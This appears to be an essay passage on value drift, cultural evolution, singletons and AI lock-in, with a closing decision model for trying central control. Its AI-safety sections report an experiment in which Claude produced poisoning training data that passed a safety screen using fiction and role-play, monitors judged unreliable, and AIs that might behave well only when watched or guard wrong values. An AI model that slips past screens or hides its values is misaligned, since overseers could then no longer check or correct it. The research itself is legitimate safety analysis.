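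Countries' values can also move apart while changing in the same direction. Average income roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On the scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Rich countries still tend to have similar values, but Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth changed Western values more than it changed values elsewhere. They also found that divergence has slowed and that countries in the same region have become more alike.

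These results show that attitudes can change greatly within one adult lifetime, without war or famine replacing one population with another. They are weaker evidence about terminal values. An Australian who came to accept divorce may always have wanted families to be happy, and changed their mind only about whether unhappy couples should stay together.

### Rules found almost everywhere

Other evidence suggests that much has stayed the same. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from every inhabited region for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. The search covered 3,460 paragraphs from sources published over 300 years and found 962 judgements.

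In 961 of the passages, people approved of the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, an island society in the Pacific, where people could admire open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid. In seven other passages, people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The result, 961 out of 962, is less decisive than it sounds. Coders could count a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made positive results more likely. They also found approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine societies, though anthropologists may not have written about it in the others. In a published comment on the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little obvious connection with cooperation.

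Societies that agree on these rules can still differ greatly. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with some putting family before the wider group and others doing the opposite. Societies also differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slaveholder could therefore follow these rules by loving his children, keeping his promises, fighting bravely and leaving his neighbour's goods alone.

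The historical changes therefore look more like shifts in how people ranked shared values, and how widely they applied them, than the complete loss of a value. Foragers and farmers balanced equality and order differently, but both cared about their children and friends. This offers some reassurance that not every change in values is fatal, but much less reassurance about losing joy or consciousness altogether, because no human society has lived without either.

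### Why a random walk looks like progress

People who look back through history usually find that values gradually became more like their own. They would see the same pattern if values had changed at random, so it does not by itself show moral progress.

If a society's values take one random step each generation, their distance from where they started typically grows with the square root of the number of generations. People 100 generations ago would be about 10 steps from us, people 25 generations ago about 5, and our parents one. People would therefore seem more sensible to us the closer they lived to the present, even though the steps were random. Someone at the start looking forward would see values move steadily away from their own, which would look to them like decline.

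People can still learn things about morality. Those who stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in witchcraft had a reason their ancestors could have understood. But people's approval of the values they ended up with is not enough to show that they learned something. Stronger evidence would be societies with little contact repeatedly reaching the same conclusion, since random changes tend to make societies' values diverge even when they start out the same.

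The survey results are mixed on this test. Countries moved apart overall, as they would if values changed at random, but many Western countries moved in the same direction, which independent random steps would not produce. Those countries also trade, share media and copy one another, so their agreement does not count as many separate discoveries.

### Abolition might have gone differently

The abolition of slavery is perhaps the best example of a change in values that almost everyone now welcomes. If it was bound to happen, it is good evidence that values tend to improve over time. But it may have depended on events that could easily have gone another way.

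Slavery had existed in many farming societies for thousands of years when twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787 to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Britain then used its navy and treaties to pressure other countries. Dozens of countries abolished slavery, but many of those decisions were partly a result of the same campaign, so together they are weaker evidence about how values change than the same number of independent decisions would be.

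If industrial economies can coexist with many different values, as Bisin argues, then industrialisation did not guarantee the abolition of slavery. Enslaved people in the American South grew cotton for steam-powered mills in England, and in the twentieth century Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a vast scale. Someone who agrees with Morris could argue that industrial societies would have given up slavery anyway, but these cases count against that.

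If the abolition of slavery did depend on luck, we cannot infer from it that the next change in values will go well. But abolition also shows the danger of fixing values in place, since a power that had locked in the world's prevailing values in 1700 would very probably have locked in slavery.

### One species

Every change described so far happened among humans. Foragers, Greek farmers and Australian survey respondents all had human brains and felt pain and hunger, and nearly all of them formed attachments to other people. Biology may have kept human values within limits that will not apply to AIs.

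Culture can still produce large and lasting differences within the limits set by biology. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for many centuries, even though parts of southern China have a similar climate and similar crops. Technology has probably changed values even more over longer periods. Much of the change in early farmers' values seems to have come after they took up farming, and they did not need to become fonder of hierarchy before they started. Advanced AI would be another large technological change, and it would also add minds that need not share our biology. If technology drives changes in values and biology limits them, the past could be a poor guide to a future with much more technological change and much weaker biological limits.

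Hanson, who thinks that people are extremely malleable, can reply that biology never limited values very much. If so, a future with AIs would resemble the past more closely. But something has kept moral rules similar across the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues examined. They attribute the similarity to a mixture of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of living together. Bloom complained that they don't separate the two.

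That distinction matters a great deal for AIs. If people everywhere respect property because they all face disputes over resources, AIs with similar disputes might arrive at similar rules. But an AI that reproduces by copying a file may have nothing comparable to parental love, if humans love their children because mammals that neglected their young left few descendants. We cannot tell from the historical record which human values come from shared problems and which from shared biology, because every society that faced those problems has also shared human biology.

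### Hanson's cultural drift thesis

Hanson has lost much of his own confidence in recent change. In a 2024 talk, which a critic summarised in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem". He called the problem "modernity's monoculture mistake" in an essay for Quillette, which he discussed on The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*.

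Hanson gives the fullest account in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. People prosper because they can copy useful habits from one another, and competition determines which habits last. Some habits can vary from person to person, but others belong to a whole culture, because people insist that everyone follow them or because they work only if most people do. Hanson compares these shared habits to a company's rules on paperwork, which an employee cannot change alone. Such rules improve mainly when companies with bad rules fail and companies with good ones grow.

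Selection among whole cultures therefore requires many cultures. Hanson estimates that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. They lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a harmful marriage custom might soon be absorbed by its neighbours. They also tried hard not to change, and technology changed slowly enough that they had centuries to adjust to anything new.

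All of this has since changed. Governments merged peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks the world's elites have since formed something close to a single culture. Wealth, medicine and peace let badly adapted cultures survive for a long time. Rapid economic growth keeps changing which habits work best. Since about 1900, artists, activists and youth movements have set out to change culture, usually for reasons unrelated to whether the new habits would help a society last.

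A simple model shows why this combination worries him. Let m be the gap between a culture's habits and those that would serve it best. In each generation, selection closes a share s of the gap, and then the culture takes a random step of length δ. After many generations, the gap settles at a typical size of

δ / √(2s − s²)

The gap can grow without anyone choosing worse habits. If selection closes half the gap in each generation, the typical gap is about 1.2 steps. If it closes only 1 per cent, the typical gap is about 7 steps. If the steps also become five times longer, because people experiment more or technology keeps changing what works, the gap grows to about 35 of the original steps.

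### Low fertility and what might follow

Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. He attributes it to about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents will give each child a lot of attention. He finds it suspicious that so many trends lower birth rates at once. He thinks that if selection were still working on whole cultures, it should have stopped habits that shrink a population.

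He expects falling population to shrink the economy and slow innovation almost to a halt. Religious groups that have many children and keep apart from the wider culture would then become dominant, much as Christians did in the Roman Empire. His examples are the Amish and the Haredim, strictly observant Jews. He says both groups double in size about every twenty years.

There are about 400,000 Amish today. If they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300 years. They would need more than Hanson's "couple centuries" to dominate unless everyone else declined a long way or other groups grew alongside them. If they doubled every thirty years instead, there would be only about 410 million after 300 years.

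Hanson speaks well of the people in both groups, but says they do not share the value he cares about most, open intellectual inquiry. He also expects democracy and equality between the sexes to be at risk. He does not think anyone can save all of present-day culture, so he advises choosing a few things worth keeping and attaching them to a way of life that can survive and grow. For example, someone who hides thousands of memory sticks full of music for later generations should include a computer program that helps the finder earn a living. Otherwise, people who sit and listen to the music may lose out to people who destroy it.

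The title of another interview, Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, expresses the same idea. In it, Hanson argues that the present world order will probably collapse unless it changes course radically, and that something more adaptive will replace it. A successor with admirable values would not keep them for long if they prevented it from surviving.

### Objections to the drift thesis

The critic who summarised the 2024 talk asked from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem, and argued that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection among cultures is working as it should. Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that would be lost, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

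This is a reasonable answer, but it is close to Nesov's 2010 complaint about slow loss. Unlike Nesov, Hanson thinks that we can protect only a few values, and that they will last only if they belong to a culture that can compete.

The forecast of stalled innovation is easier to dispute. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer notes that Hanson draws on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution, think universities and research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

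AI could overturn the forecast. Hanson accepts that if machines as capable as people become cheap before the decline goes too far, they could replace the missing workers and inventors. He doubted that this would happen within the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. Recent progress in AI makes his doubt much less convincing. But AI would not make culture better adapted, and it might worsen the underlying problem by speeding up change.

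High-fertility groups may also not stay separate. The interviewer pointed out that many secular people have parents or grandparents from large religious families, and that Israel has a range of communities between the strictest and the most secular. Perhaps some children of strict groups will keep leaving and sustain liberal culture. Hanson thinks this can continue only while they have a large and attractive civilisation to join. After Rome declined, people who drifted away from strict Christianity did not rebuild Roman civilisation.

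National averages on 27 of 40 survey questions have moved apart since 1981, which is also strange if the world is becoming a monoculture. Hanson could say that he is talking about elites, that most of the loss of variety happened before 1981, and that parenting and schooling matter more for survival than opinions about euthanasia. These replies are fair, but they show how much his claim depends on which differences he counts. When his interviewer asked for an index of cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part would be weighing the different dimensions.

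Low fertility may also have a cause other than drift. Hanson suggested in a 2015 review that people's values depend on wealth, so people everywhere respond to it in similar ways. If having fewer children is one of those responses, even a hundred thousand rich, independent cultures might all have had low birth rates at first. Variety would still help in the long run if some cultures resisted the decline, but the shared decline would not show that a single culture had gone wrong.

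### What Hanson trusts

Hanson's drift thesis departs less from his earlier views than it first appears. When he accepted changed values in 2008 and 2010, he assumed that competition would keep our descendants capable and growing. He now thinks competition no longer does this for the most important parts of culture. He still expects ems, AI and starships eventually, but perhaps only after a long delay.

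The thesis makes his earlier appeal to precedent even harder to use, because the values that most readers would defend today spread during the centuries in which he says the process broke. Someone who loves those values has reason to fear both drift, which may leave their culture unable to survive, and renewed competition, which may remove what they love about it.

One of the remedies Hanson lists shows how much people might have to give up. He suggests letting profit-seeking businesses make more of the decisions that shared norms now control. His example in the interview is an orphanage that raises children and sells them at 18, which he says would certainly produce plenty of children. He acknowledges that the law forbids this as slavery and says it isn't his preferred solution, but he thinks it belongs on the list. Most people would rather accept a shrinking population than bring back slavery,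 whose abolition is the best evidence that values can improve.

Hanson's new fear also counts against any plan to give the whole world one set of values. A single world culture would have no rivals to expose its mistakes, and it could arise without a singleton, as the monoculture he describes did. He might worry less about a singleton that protected thousands of separate ways of life than about a world of independent states whose leaders all wanted the same things.

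## Whether a single power could arise and keep values fixed

Anyone who hopes a single power will prevent value drift must believe that such a power can arise and that its own values will then stay fixed. People who fear a permanent tyranny must believe much the same.

### The dispute over local takeoff

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. He thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about whether ability comes mostly from a few deep insights into how minds work or from a lot of accumulated knowledge and small improvements.

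Hanson's example of accumulation was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It looked well placed to improve its way past the rest of the world, if any small group could, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

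Hanson distinguished a mind's "architecture" (its most important and least modular features) from its "content", the many small parts that developers can add one at a time. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and parts, the whole industry could grow very quickly without one project leaving the others behind. Architecture could put one project far ahead only if a long series of powerful insights were within easy reach. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's ability would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought that taking over the world would require more than sixty doublings.

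Yudkowsky's main example was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a similar design, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Modest changes to a mind can therefore have enormous effects, and he saw no reason for this to stop at the human level. Evolution built the brain haphazardly, and neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. An AI that corrected such flaws in itself would become better at finding more of them. Yudkowsky thought it might take years before this process took off, and said his argument would still hold if the rise that followed lasted two years.

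Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. The brain's flaws show that better minds are possible, but they do not show how fast anyone could design one, or that a single project would make most of the discoveries. Yudkowsky also had a stronger point, that AIs as a group could far surpass humans even if no AI outpaced the others. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but not a reason to expect a singleton.

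### How close the race is now

Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been partly right. Hanson expected ems to arrive before directly built AI, and Yudkowsky expected the opposite, which is what happened. But Yudkowsky also thought a small group of programmers could teach a well-designed mind what it needed at first. Today's leading systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing and run on chips from a worldwide industry, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind.

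The leading developers are also close together. As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and its model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its result. Two companies would be unlikely to reach the same major result so close together if one were far ahead. However, both have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders cannot see the full gap.

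The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A month later, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help is making up for research problems that are getting harder.

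*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If the forecast is right, the whole field will accelerate, but it doesn't show whether one project will get far ahead of the others.

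A small lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose two labs follow the same path and one is three months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, on some suitable measure, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The leader could get this far ahead without a secret insight. Hanson guessed that the next era of growth would double the world economy every week to every month, so his confidence that no project would dominate depends on rivals copying one another faster as growth speeds up. AI might help them copy faster, but a government could order its leading lab to keep its methods secret.

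The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument about countries in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others, because accelerating growth can turn even a small lead into a decisive one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet. These might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth, so the country could outgrow its rivals without attacking them.

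### Other ways to escape competition

Humanity might also stop competition from deciding the future even if no project or country wins a race. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He counts the spread of farming as a past example. Such a future could be good or bad, and the definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. A compromise between the main powers counts as a chosen future, even if none of them is fully satisfied with it.

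Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a military advantage for defenders so large that communities can ignore their competitors. If at least one of these is necessary, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who thinks that each condition has an even chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to give each condition a chance of about 80 per cent. These figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI. They also give only a minimum, because a world government could exist and still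 let competition run, or collapse after a million years with most of the future still to come.

A world government might form voluntarily if national elites gradually gave power to international bodies. At present such bodies rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country trying to build a bomb, but it has no army. Assadi also warns against considering only the institutions that exist now. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

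One country might conquer the others if its economy suddenly grew much faster than theirs. During the industrial revolution, Britain went from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that starts with 15 per cent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 per cent. That seems too high, because a country that started there and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would finish with about 76 per cent. Even a much poorer rival can be hard to conquer. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might not need a large economic lead.

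Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves.

States find this harder, partly because they cannot guarantee that they will keep an agreement in the future. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving it 60 per cent of the land, but the weaker country may fear that its neighbour will use the new land to demand the rest. Some futurists have proposed that rivals jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement against either side. Each country would then have to be sure that the other had not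 tampered with the design. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software to inspect nuclear warheads, trying to make it falsify results without expert readers of the code noticing. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

Assadi thinks AI might make coordination much easier, but he doubts that AIs will simply read one another's code and trust what they find. If they resemble present systems, their networks may be almost as hard to interpret as brains. He also points out that the more strongly someone believes competition decides most of history, the less they should expect that a deliberate effort to stop competition would succeed.

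### Copying values without error

A single power would also have to keep its values fixed once it was established. The fullest argument that it could is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who circulated an earlier version in 2022. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would build them.

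They start with the preservation of information. Writing preserves a lawgiver's words, but nobody can ask the lawgiver how they apply to a case the text does not mention. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands its founders' purposes and consult it whenever a hard case arose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

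Computers can also make copying errors very rare. Suppose that each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the result is wrong only if at least two copies flip, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 100 million. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution should keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

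An institution also needs loyal agents to carry out its goals. AI systems that shared those goals could replace the soldiers and successors that past regimes depended on. Such systems could far outnumber people, so the institution could watch anyone who might build a weapon or a rival state. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI of roughly human ability would be enough for this. They also think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than today's companies, because it could ban competing systems and use very slow and expensive methods to check its own.

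*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that an AI's goals could change even with perfect storage. The AI has to learn about a changing world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, correctly processing new information could change them. To counter this, the institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier state. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and let several copies with different backgrounds vote on difficult decisions.

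A vote among the copies corrects random errors, but it would not help if every copy had the same weakness. If a clever argument persuades one copy to abandon the founders' goal, it may well persuade the others. The institution could show the copies the evidence in different orders and see whether their verdicts agree. If that failed, it could refuse to consider the argument. In the extreme case, it might stop all philosophy and technological progress.

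Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a civilisation could stagnate on Earth for millions of years. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if no aliens interfere. But they admit they have not ruled out every source of drift.

### How the future's course might be set early

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critic's post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, set out the contentious claims behind this comparison, including that society is fairly easy to shape now and that history tends to be flexible at first and rigid later.

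MacAskill's 2025 essay gives reasons to expect rigidity, even though history so far has been full of change. Change has come because leaders die, children reject their parents' views, inventions upset the existing order and foreign armies invade. Advanced technology could weaken each of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design a population that sincerely approves of them. Once people had invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology would no longer cause upheaval.

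A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each stage, they would have about a 21 per cent chance of surviving thirty stages, which would last more than ten billion years in total. By contrast, a government with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each decade would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The argument depends on each period of security being long enough to prepare for one twice as long. No past government has managed this for long, but none has had AI to help.

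MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, with most of the reduction coming from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He gives no calculation for the figure. He also thinks that values could become fixed without a single power in control. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely, and the first division of space would shape everything that followed. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against fixing today's values, because locking in our best guesses would risk preserving errors we cannot yet see.

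### Rivals, copies and hard cases

Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's 2022 book, but disagreed with its treatment of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His main objection had already come up in Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, which defends the idea that societies could become stable for billions of years. Karnofsky accepts that even a government with complete control at home could face attack from abroad, and that better technology might not change this. The government might then have to abandon its values to keep up, as Bostrom had argued. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made the same point about immortal rulers and AI institutions, arguing that if several of them had conflicting values, natural selection would start again among them.

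This is a serious problem for any plan that leaves rivals in place. MacAskill responds that countries could give their military and police AIs a shared treaty to enforce, provided they could inspect each other's systems. This proposal has the same difficulty as the treaty bots. Karnofsky suggests that powers might avoid war because it is too risky, but a cold war can also change what a society values.

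He describes three possible futures: governments make whatever they choose permanent, rivalry fills the galaxy with beings that do little except compete for resources, or societies remain free and unpredictable. The third may require measures to prevent the other two, so even people who want values to stay open may need some lasting rules.

A singleton could also come into conflict with itself. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But *AGI and Lock-in* warns that copies of a person may fight, because each cares about its own happiness. Every copy of Stalin might want to be in charge. AIs that care about a shared goal and not about themselves would avoid this problem, although copies in distant places could still come to interpret the goal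 differently. A central authority could settle their disputes, but the singleton would then depend on that authority staying loyal.

Even a loyal authority will face cases that its founders never considered. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote for each adult, and an em makes a million copies of itself the day before an election. The founders might have wanted to let every copy vote, let only the original vote, or abandon the rule. An AI that knew them well could make a good guess, but if they had no view, it would have to extend their values to the new case, and two equally faithful AIs might do this differently. An institution can avoid the problem by banning ems, but it would lose whatever good they might have brought, and fixing its values more completely would require banning more such changes.

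### What training does to values today

Developers already try to give AI systems lasting values, with uneven results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) tested several methods on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. After they trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but not its results on separate audits.

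Jack Lindsey (December 2026), writing for the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less encouraging, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods carry over to new situations and one does not. Developers cannot yet count on their training to carry over.

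Checking is difficult too. A complete explanation of how a model works has proved hard to find, so Lindsey's team is shifting to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would corrupt a small model and still pass a safety screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. An institution that let its AIs train their own successors would need much better screening.

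These experiments are weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would keep its values for a million years. They measure behaviour on particular tests, and a model can behave well without having the values its developers intended. Greater ability might help, since a system that understands the reasons for a rule can apply it sensibly to a new case, but it might also let the system recognise a test and behave well only while someone is watching. Today's failures don't show that lasting values are impossible either, because competing companies cannot spend decades checking one model, while a power without rivals could.

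The results give more reason to doubt that an AI would preserve good values than to doubt that it would preserve bad ones. Training can fail to give an AI the intended values and still leave it with others that it works to protect. If AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, one project could gain control before anyone knows how to tell whether its AI has the intended values. If the AI doesn't have them, resetting it to a saved copy would not help, because the copy would have the same wrong values.

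## Weighing changed values against central control

An AI given control might turn out to have the wrong values, but leaving values to competition is a gamble too. To choose between them, someone has to estimate what each is likely to be worth. Let C be the worth of a future that stays competitive, G the worth of a future under a good singleton, and B the worth of a future under a bad one. Let p be the chance that the singleton turns out good, and W the cost of trying to create it, including any war the attempt provokes. Trying for control is the better choice if

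pG + (1 − p)B − W > C

*No easy eutopia* uses gambles to define a scale for these quantities. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve counts as 1. A future is worth 0.8 to you if you would be just as happy with an 80 per cent chance of the best future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction.

The table shows the lowest p at which control is worth trying, if a good singleton would achieve the best future (G = 1) and the attempt itself reduces the expected value by 0.05. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

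| Worth of the competitive future (C) | Bad singleton worth 0 | Bad singleton worth −0.5 | Bad singleton worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A negative B means a future worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny whose subjects live in misery. Someone who expects almost nothing from competition, and thinks a failed singleton would merely leave the future empty, should accept a 6 per cent chance of success, while someone who expects competition to achieve four-fifths of what is possible should want at least 85 per cent. But if a bad singleton would be terrible enough, C matters much less, and even someone who expects almost nothing from competition should want a high chance of success.

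### When "almost any risk" is worth taking

Yudkowsky thought we should take almost any risk to avoid a future in which nobody wants good things for their own sake. That follows only if C is close to zero and a bad singleton is not much worse. The failure he usually describes meets the second condition, because a universe of paperclips is worthless but contains nobody who suffers. A dictator who used AI to stage a coup might create something much worse. His conclusion is therefore more plausible if the main danger is an indifferent AI than if it is an obedient AI with a cruel owner.

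The inequality also assumes that the attempt produces a singleton of some kind. If it succeeds only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the world competitive, the condition becomes

pG + (1 − p)B − W/q > C

If an attempt has only a one in ten chance of producing a singleton, the loss from trying is in effect ten times as large. With C at 0.01 and B at 0, this raises the break-even p from 0.06 to 0.51. With C at 0.8, no value of p is high enough to justify the attempt. Hanson's objection to attempting a world government "anytime soon" makes most sense in these terms, because a premature attempt is likely both to fail and to start a fight.

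Competition might also end in a singleton that nobody planned, which Bostrom gives as one reason to create one in advance. Otherwise, a state or a single person with a sudden technological lead might take everything, whereas a singleton that people had agreed on beforehand could share the benefits more equally. If lasting competition would be worth 0.6, but there is an even chance that a winner ends it and creates a future worth nothing, C is only 0.3. With B at 0, the break-even p falls from 0.65 to 0.35.

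### Does worth keep rising with resources?

People who agree about what competition will do can still disagree widely about C. Suppose competition leaves people with good values in control of 1 per cent of everything, and the rest goes to waste. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so these people would have 200 million. If the worth of a future rises in proportion to the resources that people use well, C is 0.01. If worth levels off, so that one flourishing galaxy is already 90 per cent as good as things can get, C is above 0.9. The same forecast therefore supports gambling on a singleton at odds of 6 per cent in the first case, but not at any odds below 95 per cent in the second.

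Moorhouse and MacAskill test intuitions about this with what they call a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Cultures vary, war has ended, nature thrives, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably call this close to ideal. The proportional view implies that it is almost worthless compared with the best possible future, since even a perfect society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The view also implies that someone should give up the common-sense utopia for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, which is a good reason to doubt it.

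But views on which worth levels off also have difficulties. If the limit applies to the worth of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. The curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so worth is in practice proportional again. This problem is avoided only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes.

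The view might add up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each total. If one star system of wonderful lives gets more than halfway to the upper limit, one star system of equally terrible lives gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation with flourishing lives around every star but one, and misery around that one, would then lose more than half its worth. A competitive future could therefore score badly even if nearly everyone in it were happy, since scoring well would require having no cruel colonies at all.

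Alternatively, the view might subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. A few pockets of misery would then matter little, and C could be high. But if a million galaxies of good lives cancelled out a million galaxies of bad ones, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total from zero to nearly ideal, which seems absurd. Difficulties like these are why Moorhouse and MacAskill found an "easygoing" view hard to construct.

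How well people use resources could matter as much as how many they have. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. *No easy eutopia* cites a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. If the best experiences are that exceptional, ordinary contentment across the galaxies may fall far short of what was possible.

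This lowers G as well as C. Suppose a well-meaning singleton fills the universe with pleasant, ordinary lives worth 0.1 of the best, while competition would produce 0.01. The singleton's future is ten times better, but with the same W and with B at 0, the break-even p rises from 0.06 to 0.6. A narrow target therefore supports central control only if the controlling power would aim at it.

### Whose satisfaction counts?

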